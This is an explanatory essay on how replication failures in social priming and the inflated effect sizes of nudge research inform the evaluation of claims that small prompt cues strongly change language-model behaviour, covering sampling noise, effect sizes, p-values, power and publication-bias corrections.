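# What human priming and nudge research teaches about checking claims of subtle control over language models

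## What does a claim of subtle control say, and what is needed to judge it?

A claim of subtle control is a claim that a small cue changes behaviour strongly, predictably and across many situations. A cue is a feature of the input or setting, such as a phrase, a label or a preselected option. Such claims are familiar from research on people. Psychologists who studied social priming argued that exposure to an idea changes a person's later social behaviour without the person noticing the influence. Other researchers studied nudges, which change how options appear but not the options themselves or their costs. More recently, AI researchers have made similar claims about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

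One example comes from each field. *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after doing a puzzle full of words about old age. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models did better on many tasks when the request ended with a sentence such as "This is very important to my career". Each claim has five parts, any one of which can be wrong while the others are right.

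| Part | Bargh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Scrambled sentences with words such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle" | One of eleven emotional sentences added to the request |
| Outcome | Seconds to walk 9.75 metres, by hidden stopwatch | Scores on automatically graded tasks, plus human ratings of longer texts |
| Size | 8.28 seconds against 7.30, then 8.20 against 7.23 in a repeat | Relative gains of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another |
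| Range | Two samples of 30 students at one university; the general claim concerns social behaviour | 45 graded tasks and six models; the general claim concerns large language models |
| Explanation | The words activate a stereotype of old people, which alters behaviour without awareness | Models have a grasp of emotional intelligence |

### How each part can fail

Researchers usually change more than the cue they name. Adding a sentence about someone's career to a request adds emotion, but it also makes the request longer and puts new words between the task and the answer. If a neutral sentence of the same length helped just as much, emotion would not explain the improvement.

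Errors in measuring outcomes are harder to see. Stopwatch times are reliable only if the person timing is not biased towards the expected result. Test scores depend on how answers are graded, so a phrase that only gets a model to use a format the grader accepts will raise its score without improving its reasoning. Walking time was also a proxy for social behaviour, and task scores were a proxy for ability, so conclusions about behaviour or ability require a further inference.

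A claim may get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. "The words made students walk more slowly" describes both a slowdown of one second over ten metres, which is striking, and a slowdown of a twentieth of a second, which would be a curiosity.

Bargh and colleagues made a claim with a broad range, that features of a situation often trigger social behaviour automatically. They ran companion experiments on rudeness and hostility to support it, but all the participants were undergraduates at New York University. Li and colleagues started from a wider base, but their six models dated from 2023, and developers replace models every few months.

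The explanation is the part of the claim that an experiment tests least directly. Students might walk slowly because words like "lonely" and "bitter" made them sad, though Bargh and colleagues tested this possibility separately and rejected it. A model's score might rise because the model has emotional intelligence, or for a simpler reason, such as that high-stakes phrases tend to precede careful answers in its training text. The choice of explanation matters in practice because each implies different results for a new phrase or a new model.

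### Models, prompts and chance

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. The prompt is the text the model receives before it begins to answer. It includes the user's question and often the developer's instructions, earlier conversation or retrieved documents. Every token of the prompt enters the calculation, so almost any added phrase will shift the probabilities a little.

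The decoder usually picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, which engineers call sampling. This is why the same prompt can produce different answers. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, the decoder should in theory always pick the most likely token, according to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run, or in one round of training. A run repeats exactly if the model, text, settings, seed and numerical conditions in the computer are all the same.

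Those numerical conditions are hard to keep constant. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how the outputs of models accessed over the internet still vary at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) lists this effect among the causes, along with differences in hardware and running conditions.

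Chance alone can look like an effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and adding a phrase to the prompt changes nothing. If someone runs the prompt once without the phrase and once with it, the two answers will still differ 48% of the time. The problem remains even on a full test of many questions. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model on the same test can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models.

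Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise but can exaggerate a small effect. If a phrase raises the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51%, a model at temperature zero switches from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". With ordinary sampling, the same phrase changes two answers in a hundred. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, unless they want to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

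An AI agent runs a language model in a loop in which it plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, observes the results, and acts again. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text for a person to read. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that, given the same complaint on different runs, may ask a clarifying question, check the account, or recommend passing the case to a human. One different token early on can lead to a different purchase or refund. Agents also vary for reasons outside the model, because fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or a stock list from changing. An experiment on cues and agents has to keep these outside conditions fixed or measure how much they change.

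### Putting numbers on an effect

Psychologists usually measure the size of an effect with d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values spread around their average. Average reaction times of 500 and 520 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50 give d = 0.4. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, explains that when d is 0.4, two people picked at random, one from each group, differ in the expected direction 61% of the time. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, considers these labels arbitrary and points out that an effect of 0.1 matters a great deal if it is a reliable fall in suicides. A shortcut formula in the same paper gives a d of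 about 1.0 for the first walking result.

Comparing d between people and models can be misleading because the standard deviation reflects different things. In a human study, it mostly reflects differences between people. When one model answers the same prompt repeatedly, its answers may barely vary, so even a small shift can give a large d. For example, a shift of one point on a 100-point scale gives d = 2 if the standard deviation across runs is half a point.

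For outcomes that are rates, such as the share of questions a model gets right, the percentage-point difference is a plainer measure than the relative gain. A rise from 50% to 54% is four percentage points, or a relative gain of 8%. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but a relative gain of 100%. Li and colleagues state their headline results as relative gains, which are hard to interpret without the starting scores.

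The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from sample to sample. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so if 100 people's reaction times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, their average has a standard error of 5 milliseconds. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of four percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 72% to 88%.

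The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both are uncertain. If each score has a standard error of four points, the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so a six-point gain from a phrase could easily be due to chance. Asking the model the same questions with and without the phrase reduces this error, because questions that are easy without the phrase tend to be easy with it. If the two sets of marks correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to four points. Repeated answers to the same question do not count as new questions, so ten answers to each of 100 questions are not a sample of 1,000 questions.

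The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero effect as the one observed, assuming that the cue does nothing and that everything else in the statistical model is correct. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) shows how heavily p depends on precision: a difference of 3 gives p = 0.13 when the standard error is 2, and p = 0.003 when it is 1. People often take p for the probability that the cue does nothing. The American Statistical Association warned against that reading in a 2016 statement, summarised in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). The p-value can't be that probability, because its calculation already assumes that the cue does nothing.

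Statistical power is the chance that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. Brysbaert calculates that two groups of 100 people each give 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.4. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power, both will reach significance at most 64% of the time, and only one will 32% of the time. A single failed replication is therefore weak evidence against an effect unless the replication was large.

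Low power is most damaging when combined with publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Brysbaert gives the example of a line of research in which each study tests 20 people in both conditions. These studies reach significance only when the observed d is above 0.47, so if journals publish only significant results, a true effect of 0.2 will always be reported as 0.47 or more.

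Preregistration is a public, time-stamped commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data exist. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds that researchers must report every analysis they planned. For a test of an emotional phrase, the plan might specify 500 questions, ten runs of each, and a gain of at least two percentage points as the threshold for success. A vague plan does little to constrain the analysis. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, contrast "We excluded extreme results" with a rule, fixed in advance, that removes reaction times more than three standard deviations from the average of their condition. The first wording lets researchers decide what counts as extreme after seeing the results. A p-value loses its stated meaning when the analysis can be chosen this way, because its calculation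 assumes that nobody chose the analysis for the result it gave.

### Whether, how much, and where else

Reports of cue effects often conflate three questions: whether the cue has any effect, how large the effect is, and whether it also occurs in other settings.

A p-value bears only on whether a cue has any effect, and a large enough study will detect effects too small to matter. For example, if a model gets about 80% of questions right and a phrase adds one percentage point, a study with 50,000 separate questions in each condition gives a p-value below 0.001. With 40 questions in each condition, a phrase that raises the score from 80% to 90% gives a p-value of about 0.2. The second phrase may well have the larger effect, but the study is too small to tell. Nearly every added word shifts a language model's probabilities slightly, so "the cue has some effect" is a particularly weak finding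 about these models.

The effect size and its confidence interval show how much the cue does. In the small study just described, the interval runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about 25. That range is more useful than the word "nonsignificant" to someone deciding whether to use the phrase or guard against it.

A close replication, which follows the original procedure as nearly as possible, can confirm that an effect exists and refine the estimate of its size, but it doesn't test whether the cue works in other settings. Testing that requires deliberately varying the people, wording, task or model. Results may then differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity, and an average can hide these differences. If a phrase adds ten points to one model's score and takes ten from another's, the average effect is zero. Someone who tested only the first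 model might also recommend the phrase for the second, where it lowers the score.

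## What happened to the claim that unnoticed cues change what people do?

The walking experiment became the best-known result in social priming and later the field's best-known failure. Psychologists then reported many similar effects, for example that reminders of money make people more selfish and that thinking about professors raises quiz scores. When independent laboratories repeated such experiments closely, the effects mostly disappeared. Some other kinds of priming have held up well, and researchers measure them differently from the kinds that failed.

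### The experiment and its first well-known failure

Bargh and colleagues gave each student 30 sets of five words and asked for a four-word sentence from each set. One version of the puzzle contained 28 words associated with old age but none about slowness, so any slowing had to come from the students' own stereotype of old people. Afterwards the experimenter mentioned that the elevator was down the hall, and an assistant posing as someone waiting for a professor timed the walk. Students given the old-age version took about a second longer than the others (d = 1.04 in the first sample and 0.79 in the second). The researchers gave the puzzle to 19 other students to test for awareness, and only one noticed a connection with old age.

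Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels. They replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors and recruited four experimenters who did not know the original study. Each student took the puzzle out of an envelope so that the experimenter would not see which version it was. Students who saw the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was far from significant and in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

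The team next tested whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten new experimenters and 50 new students, and this time they let the experimenters know which students had seen the old-age words. In an hour-long briefing, they told half the experimenters that these students would walk slowly, and the other half that they would walk fast. The first "student" each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as the experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters timed the walks by stopwatch while the sensors recorded them.

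| Experimenters expected | Timed by | Seconds after old-age words | Seconds after neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slow walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Fast walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Fast walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

Students who had seen the old-age words actually walked more slowly when experimenters expected them to, perhaps because the experimenters behaved differently towards them. When experimenters expected fast walking instead, their stopwatch timings showed these students walking 0.63 seconds faster than the others, but the sensors showed no real difference.

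This second experiment also calls for some caution, because its four groups had about a dozen students each and the slowdown recorded by the sensors corresponds to a d above 1, as implausibly large as the original effect. It shows that expectations might produce such a result, but not that they did so in 1996. Doyen and colleagues thought that the words and the expectations had worked together, because students who saw the old-age words did not walk faster when the experimenters expected them to.

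### Bargh's objections

Bargh responded in March 2012 with an angry blog post, which he later took down. The science journalist Ed Yong went through the post's arguments one by one in *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor* (2012).

Bargh said that his experimenter knew neither the hypothesis nor which puzzle each student had received, and so could not have passed on any expectation. According to the 1996 paper, the experimenter packed the puzzles himself and then picked packets at random. The psychologist Matt Craddock pointed out that the experimenter could therefore have read both versions, but nobody has established whether he guessed their purpose. If Bargh is right, the experimenter's expectations do not explain his result, but the null result from 120 students would remain unexplained.

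Bargh also objected that the Brussels team had told students to "go straight down the hall when leaving", which he said would have drawn their attention to walking and disrupted an automatic behaviour. Those words do not appear in the paper by Doyen and colleagues. They wrote only that they had clearly directed students to the end of the corridor. Bargh's own students had heard much the same thing, that the elevator was down the hall.

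His point about the number of cue words was stronger. The Brussels puzzle had an old-age word in all 30 items, and Bargh argued that this many would make students notice the theme, which would cancel the effect. When the researchers showed students pictures of four kinds of people and asked which kind the puzzle had hinted at, those who had seen the old-age words chose the old person more often than chance. But Bargh's own puzzle had 28 such words, and Yong also notes that Bargh had written in a methods paper that more cue words make the expected behaviour more likely.

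Bargh also suggested that Belgian students might not share the American stereotype of old age. Doyen and colleagues had surveyed 80 people about adjectives they associated with old age and used the most frequent answers when adapting the word list to French. The survey supports the choice of words but does not show that Belgians associate old age with slow walking. Bargh had not tested that association in his New York students either.

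Any of these differences could in principle matter, which can be tested by removing them and running the experiment again. According to psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's *Elderly Priming*, published on Replication Index in August 2026, the Brussels team did this and the replication failed again.

### Failures published as discoveries

Other researchers had failed to reproduce the walking effect long before 2012, but they published their results as discoveries about moderators, which are conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. In the clearest example, published two years after the original study, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that students walked faster after thinking about a particular old person (*Seeing one thing and doing another*, 1998). Schimmack explains at Replication Index that the person was Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother, and that the same two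 experiments also compared ordinary old-age words with neutral words. This comparison repeated Bargh's test and gave nonsignificant effects of d = 0.25 and d = 0.29.

Dijksterhuis and colleagues called this "somewhat surprising" and suggested that a judgement task between the words and the walk had removed most of the effect. If so, the effect is much more fragile than the 1996 paper implied, since a short extra task reduced it by about three-quarters. Their abstract mentions only the faster walking, so someone who read only the abstract would have counted the paper as support for Bargh.

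In later studies, Hull and colleagues (2002) found that old-age words slowed walking mainly in self-conscious people, and Cesario and colleagues (2006) found the effect mainly in people who liked the elderly. Neither team found a significant overall difference in walking speed between old-age words and neutral ones, but Bargh cited both studies in 2012 as successful replications. The first clear success by another researcher on Schimmack's list is a 2011 study by Natalie Wyer, with an effect size of d = 0.70.

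The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to Bargh's way of counting in *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks* (2016). Researchers can test many possible moderators, and some will be significant by chance. For example, if a cue does nothing and a team tests ten unrelated moderators at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gelman asked why researchers had not tested both self-consciousness and liking for the elderly in all of the studies if these really mattered. A real moderator's effect should appear again in new data.

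Researchers ran a large test of one proposed moderator, gender. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg had reported in 1998 that people who thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia quiz than people who thought about football hooligans. In two unpublished repeats, they found a smaller difference, and only in men. A project involving 40 laboratories then followed the updated procedure. In the 23 laboratories that met all the project's criteria, with 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14 percentage points and did not vary by gender. Dijksterhuis later told the journalist Tom Chivers that the finding "did not pass the test of time" (*What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, Scientific American, 2019).

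### How likely were two successes in samples of 30?

Schimmack combined the 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012, using a statistical model that corrects for publication bias. The corrected average effect was d = 0.42. If that is the true size, Bargh and colleagues were unlikely to find the effect twice with such small samples.

With 15 people in each group, an observed d has a standard error of about √(2/15), or 0.37, and is significant only if it is above about 0.75. If the true effect is 0.42, random variation puts the observed d above that threshold in roughly one study out of five. The chance that two independent studies both reach significance is therefore 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the true effect is 0.2, that chance falls below 1%.

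Bargh may have been lucky, or something particular to his set-up may have enlarged the effect. Schimmack suggests that the word "Florida" might have slowed New York students by making them think of a laid-back South rather than of old people. A 4% event is also less remarkable when many laboratories run small studies and journals publish mainly the successes, because people then read mostly the lucky studies.

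The estimate of 0.42 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. Schimmack also gives a prediction interval of −0.10 to 1.03, the range where the true effect in a new study of this kind is likely to fall. Even a huge new study could have found almost no effect or a very large one without contradicting the earlier studies. The null result from Brussels was therefore compatible with them, and Bargh had no good reason to assume that the Brussels team had made a mistake. Schimmack adds that several researchers mentioned unpublished failures, and including these would probably lower the average.

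### Kahneman's request and his change of mind

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, made social priming famous outside psychology, telling readers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012 he sent an open letter to priming researchers, warning of a "train wreck" and urging them to replicate one another's work. He still believed in priming but worried about fraud, failed replications and unpublished null results. Schimmack calculates that a joint study of 400 people would have had about 98% power to detect an effect of d = 0.40.

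The joint effort never happened. Bargh told a journalist in 2013 that he would not ask graduate students with uncertain job prospects to work on such a stigmatised topic, and that nobody would believe his results anyway. Disbelief was a reasonable worry if he ran a replication alone, but much less so if he ran it with other laboratories or with sceptics.

*Suspect primes* (Simons and Chabris, 2023) recounts that Kahneman had changed his mind by 2017. He wrote that he had relied on "underpowered studies with unreasonably small samples" and that the effects could not be as large or as robust as his chapter had suggested. Decades earlier, he had written an influential paper on the dangers of small samples.

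Some psychologists thought his letter did harm. In *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, Sherman and Rivers (2021) argue that the letter confused weak statistics with misconduct and singled out social psychology for a fault common across psychology. They have a point about how common the fault was, since other fields of psychology also ran studies that were too small.

### What happened across many replications

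Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings, because a single failed experiment cannot settle whether social priming exists. The original studies tested 3,087 people in all, and the replications tested 30,372. The average effect was d = 0.72 in the original studies and d = 0.14 in the replications. The replication found a smaller effect than the original in 94% of cases, and only 17% of the replications were significant in the original direction.

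Some shrinkage is normal even for real effects, because publication bias inflates the first estimates. The difference between research teams is much harder to explain this way. The table divides the same 70 replications first by who ran them and then by whether they were preregistered.

| Replications | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
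| By independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Preregistered | 27 | 1 | 0.02 (−0.13 to 0.17) |
| Not preregistered | 43 | 11 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |

None of the 52 independent replications found a significant effect in the original direction, though chance alone would produce about one such result if none of the effects existed.

One explanation is that the original authors have skills that other researchers lack. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, because more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications. Other possible explanations are that the original authors reported their results more selectively or passed their expectations on to participants. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. But 11 of the 12 successes were not preregistered, and the successes had a median of 60 participants, against 132 for the failures.

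The results from the 52 independent teams count against another explanation, that priming depends on conditions nobody has identified and the teams failed to create. If it did, some teams should have created those conditions by accident, and the results should have differed by more than chance. They showed almost no variation beyond chance, so the explanation requires that all 52 teams got the conditions wrong.

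The review has limits. The teams chose which findings to repeat, and they may have chosen the ones they doubted most. The independent replications covered 35 findings, a small part of the literature, and the reviewers left out experiments that tested the same people with and without the cue.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Priming Behavior*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of the results of many studies). It covered cues that name a behaviour, such as the word "go", and cues that evoke a broader idea, such as "church" for religion. The average effect was moderate, close to Schimmack's 0.42, and it remained after several corrections for publication bias. They concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon". But Schimmack points out at Replication Index that the preregistered studies in their collection had an average effect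 of only d = 0.02.

Preregistration may have removed the selective analysis and reporting that inflated the other studies' results. But most of the preregistered studies were replications, so they may have concentrated on effects that people already doubted. Both explanations could be true, and statistical corrections cannot separate them, because the corrections depend on assumptions about how many results researchers left out and how they chose their analyses. Someone predicting the result of a new, preregistered study of this kind should start from an estimated effect near zero.

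Dai and colleagues can reply that an average hides real differences, and that priming works under some conditions and not others. Schimmack answers them in *Priming MAY Work* (2026, also at Replication Index), which he wrote partly with ChatGPT. He argues that their moderators explain too little to predict which studies will succeed. Until someone can make that prediction, researchers cannot use this defence to decide where to look for the effect.

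### The case for the defence

The defenders' best evidence involves cues related to goals people already have. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which researchers showed people words related to an action or a goal. They estimated an average effect size of 0.33 to 0.35, and found larger effects when people valued the goal. Their analysis excluded metaphorical cues, such as old-age words that are supposed to slow walking. The psychologist Esther Papies found a similar pattern with menus, where words such as "diet" and "trim figure" led to healthier choices only among people who already wanted to lose weight.

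This claim is more modest than Bargh's and easier to believe. A dieter who sees "diet" on a menu has been reminded of something she wants, and can act on it immediately. But the evidence for this claim has problems too. The management researcher Gary Latham says he set out to disprove Bargh, but found for ten years that words about success helped telephone marketers bring in more money. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) defend such effects in workplaces in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*. David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo had earlier criticised this research in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*.

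Defenders also point to conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different cue or outcome. Bargh wrote in 2012 that "dozens if not hundreds" of them supported his finding. Jeffrey Sherman considers such studies better than close replications for building a theory, and they do test whether an idea applies beyond one procedure. But researchers tend to count a success as support for the idea, while they can blame a failure on the changes they made. Readers therefore can't learn much from hundreds of published successes unless they know how many attempts there were.

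In *A Final Word on Train Wrecks* (2021), a reply to their critics, Sherman and Rivers add two complaints about the replications. They say that researchers often chose studies because they were famous or easy to run online, rather than sampling the field systematically, and that some did not check whether the cue still brought the intended idea to mind in a new group of people. The second complaint can explain a particular failure, and a simple pilot test would address it. It could explain every failure only if, again, all the independent teams had made the same kind of mistake.

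### Why some priming effects have held up

The evidence for semantic priming is much stronger. In a common experiment, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They recognise "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after "paper". "Doctor" and "nurse" are closely related, and the response follows almost at once. Simons and Chabris explain that such effects weaken as the connection between cue and response becomes more remote. On this view, it would be surprising if a word puzzle activated the idea of old age, then the idea of slowness, and then changed how someone walked a few minutes later in another place.

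Bargh's experiment used a between-person design, in which each participant saw only one version of the puzzle and was timed walking once. In a within-person design, each participant responds to all the cues, usually over hundreds of trials. Naturally fast people are then fast in every condition, so differences in speed between people no longer obscure the effect, and averaging many responses removes much of the remaining noise.

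Sherman and Rivers compared within-person and between-person designs using four well-established tasks. They first analysed all of each participant's trials, and all four effects were clear. Then they kept only each participant's first trial, which turned the same data into a between-person experiment, and only one effect was still significant (p = 0.048). They estimated that detecting semantic priming with 80% power takes 17 people in a within-person design, but 602 in a between-person design with one trial each.

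One of the four tasks is plainly social. Participants see a photograph of a Black or a White man, then judge whether a blurred drawing of another face looks threatening. They say yes more often after a photograph of a Black man. Sherman and Rivers reasonably object to critics who dismiss such results as not true social priming, because those critics are defining social priming as priming that fails.

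Low power does not explain every failure, and Sherman and Rivers do not claim that it does. They cite nine experiments by Shanks and colleagues, with 1,325 participants in total, that found no effect of romantic cues on spending. The reliable tasks also do not support Bargh's original claim, because they show only that a cue can influence a quick judgement made right after it, not that it has a lasting influence on behaviour elsewhere.

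### Mistakes that any field could repeat

Priming researchers seldom asked whether their effects were too large to be believable. In a 1979 study by Srull and Wyer, people who had unscrambled hostile sentences rated a character in a story about three points more hostile on a ten-point scale. Simons and Chabris calculate that this effect, in standard units, was more than twice the difference in height between men and women. When 22 laboratories repeated the study with over 7,000 people, the average difference was 0.08 points. Comparing an effect with familiar differences is easy, and it would have raised doubts decades earlier.

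Researchers also had too much freedom in analysing their data. In 2011 three psychologists demonstrated this by producing a deliberately absurd result, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people younger than listening to another song did. They analysed the data in many ways and reported only the analysis that worked. Someone testing phrases on a language model has the same freedom.

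Failed studies had little influence because few people could read them. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman wrote in 2012 that his own laboratory and others had failed to reproduce the walking effect, but that failures that had not passed peer review were hard to interpret. Few could pass it, because journals rarely published such failures. Researchers need somewhere to record null results, and they need to count those results when they judge a claim.

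Lieberman also argued that the walking effect did not matter much, because psychologists cared about whether priming in general affects behaviour. But the only support for the general claim came from particular experiments like the walking study. If every success strengthens a theory but every failure is blamed on the procedure used, no evidence can count against the theory. Its supporters can avoid this by stating in advance which experiment should work, who should be able to run it successfully, and how small an effect would change their minds.

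## How much do nudges change what people choose?

A nudge changes only how options are presented. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, or a city might reword its letters about unpaid fines. Social priming was supposed to work through a chain of hidden associations, whereas a nudge usually acts directly on the choice that researchers measure. Governments adopted the idea quickly and had set up more than 200 teams to design nudges by 2017 (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020, *RCTs to Scale*).

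Nudges have held up better than priming, but their average effect is probably much smaller than published studies suggest. Estimates of how much smaller depend partly on assumptions about unpublished studies.

### Several averages from one dataset

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications, with about two million participants. The average effect was d = 0.43 after a correction to the data. The paper sorted nudges into three kinds. Information nudges describe the options differently, for example by telling households how much energy their neighbours use. Structure nudges rearrange the options, for example by making one the default, which takes effect unless the person chooses otherwise. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend. All three kinds appeared to work, and structure nudges had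 the largest effects.

Mertens and colleagues also reported that effects tended to be larger in small studies than in big ones, a common sign of publication bias. They calculated that the true average would be 0.31 if this bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They thought the evidence for severe bias was incomplete and kept 0.43 as their main estimate.

Two other teams reanalysed the same data in 2022. One of them, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, estimated an average effect of 0.04 in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Many of the studies had contributed several results. When the team used only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11.

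| Kind of nudge | Unadjusted d | Adjusted d, all results (95% interval) | Adjusted d, one result per study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

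The adjusted evidence was strongly against an average effect of information nudges and moderately against one of assistance nudges. For structure nudges, and for all nudges together, the first analysis was inconclusive, and the second favoured an effect in both cases by about three to one. That is weak evidence, but more than the paper's title suggests.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections. A selection model gave an average of −0.01. Averaging only the studies with enough participants to have adequate power gave 0.07. Trim and fill, which adds mirror images of results that have no counterpart on the other side of the average, gave 0.08.

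### How a selection model infers missing studies

A selection model uses the published studies to estimate how many more studies researchers ran but did not publish. The analyst assumes that the true effects follow a particular shape of distribution, usually a bell curve whose centre and width are unknown. Each study's standard error shows how far its result is likely to differ from its true effect. For any centre and width, the analyst can calculate what share of all studies should find a significant positive effect, a nonsignificant positive effect or a negative effect.

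Next, the analyst lets the chance of publication differ between types of result. A computer searches for the combination of publication chances and bell-curve centre and width that makes the published results most probable. If the literature contains far fewer nonsignificant results than the bell curve predicts, the best fit will usually imply that many such results went unpublished.

Suppose 60 published studies found significant effects averaging 0.5, and 10 found nonsignificant effects averaging 0.1. The published average is 0.44. If the model fits best when only one in six nonsignificant results is published, that implies another 50 such studies were left unpublished. Including them at 0.1 each lowers the average to 0.30.

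Maier and colleagues combined many models and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some were selection models. Others fitted a line or curve relating each study's effect to its standard error, then used it to estimate the effect a study with no sampling error would find. That approach treats the larger effects in small studies as bias, but some of them may be real. For instance, DellaVigna and Linos note that researchers test face-to-face nudges on fewer people than they test letters on, and talking to someone may work better.

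### A record with no missing studies

The best way to deal with missing studies is to find them, as DellaVigna and Linos did when they obtained every trial that two large American nudge units ran between 2015 and July 2019. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities, and both kept a report of each trial whatever the result. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials with 26 from academic journals.

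| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Typical (median) group given a nudge | 484 people | 10,006 people |
| Smallest effect a typical test could detect with 80% power | 6.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Average uptake without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain from the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

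In the final version of *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The working paper reports that journal papers were more than four times as likely to have their best result just above the significance threshold as just below it, while the government trials showed no such jump. The researchers estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of publication.

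A gain of 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, is small but clearly above zero. At that rate, rewording a letter sent to a million people would lead about 14,000 more of them to act, at almost no extra cost. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people who knew the published literature to forecast the government figure, the median guess was four points, although those who worked on nudges for a living guessed about two.

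The journal average of 8.7 points also depended heavily on one paper. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the statistics blog Data Colada, looked up the studies with the largest effects. The top three effects came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket. An assistant dressed as an employee told shoppers, for example, that organic bananas cost no more than others, and the organic share of banana sales rose from 25% to 76%. But the experiment used the previous week's sales as its comparison, so shoppers were not randomly assigned. Dropping this paper cut the journal average to 6.4 points.

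The fourth-largest effect came from a researcher whom Cornell University had found guilty of misconduct, and the seventh-largest resulted from a copying error that turned a gain of about 5 points into 27. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the largest 37 of the 74 journal effects and found only one more study that might need to be removed. They accepted the lower figure of 6.4 points, still more than four times the government average.

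### Does the near-zero average depend on a symmetric spread?

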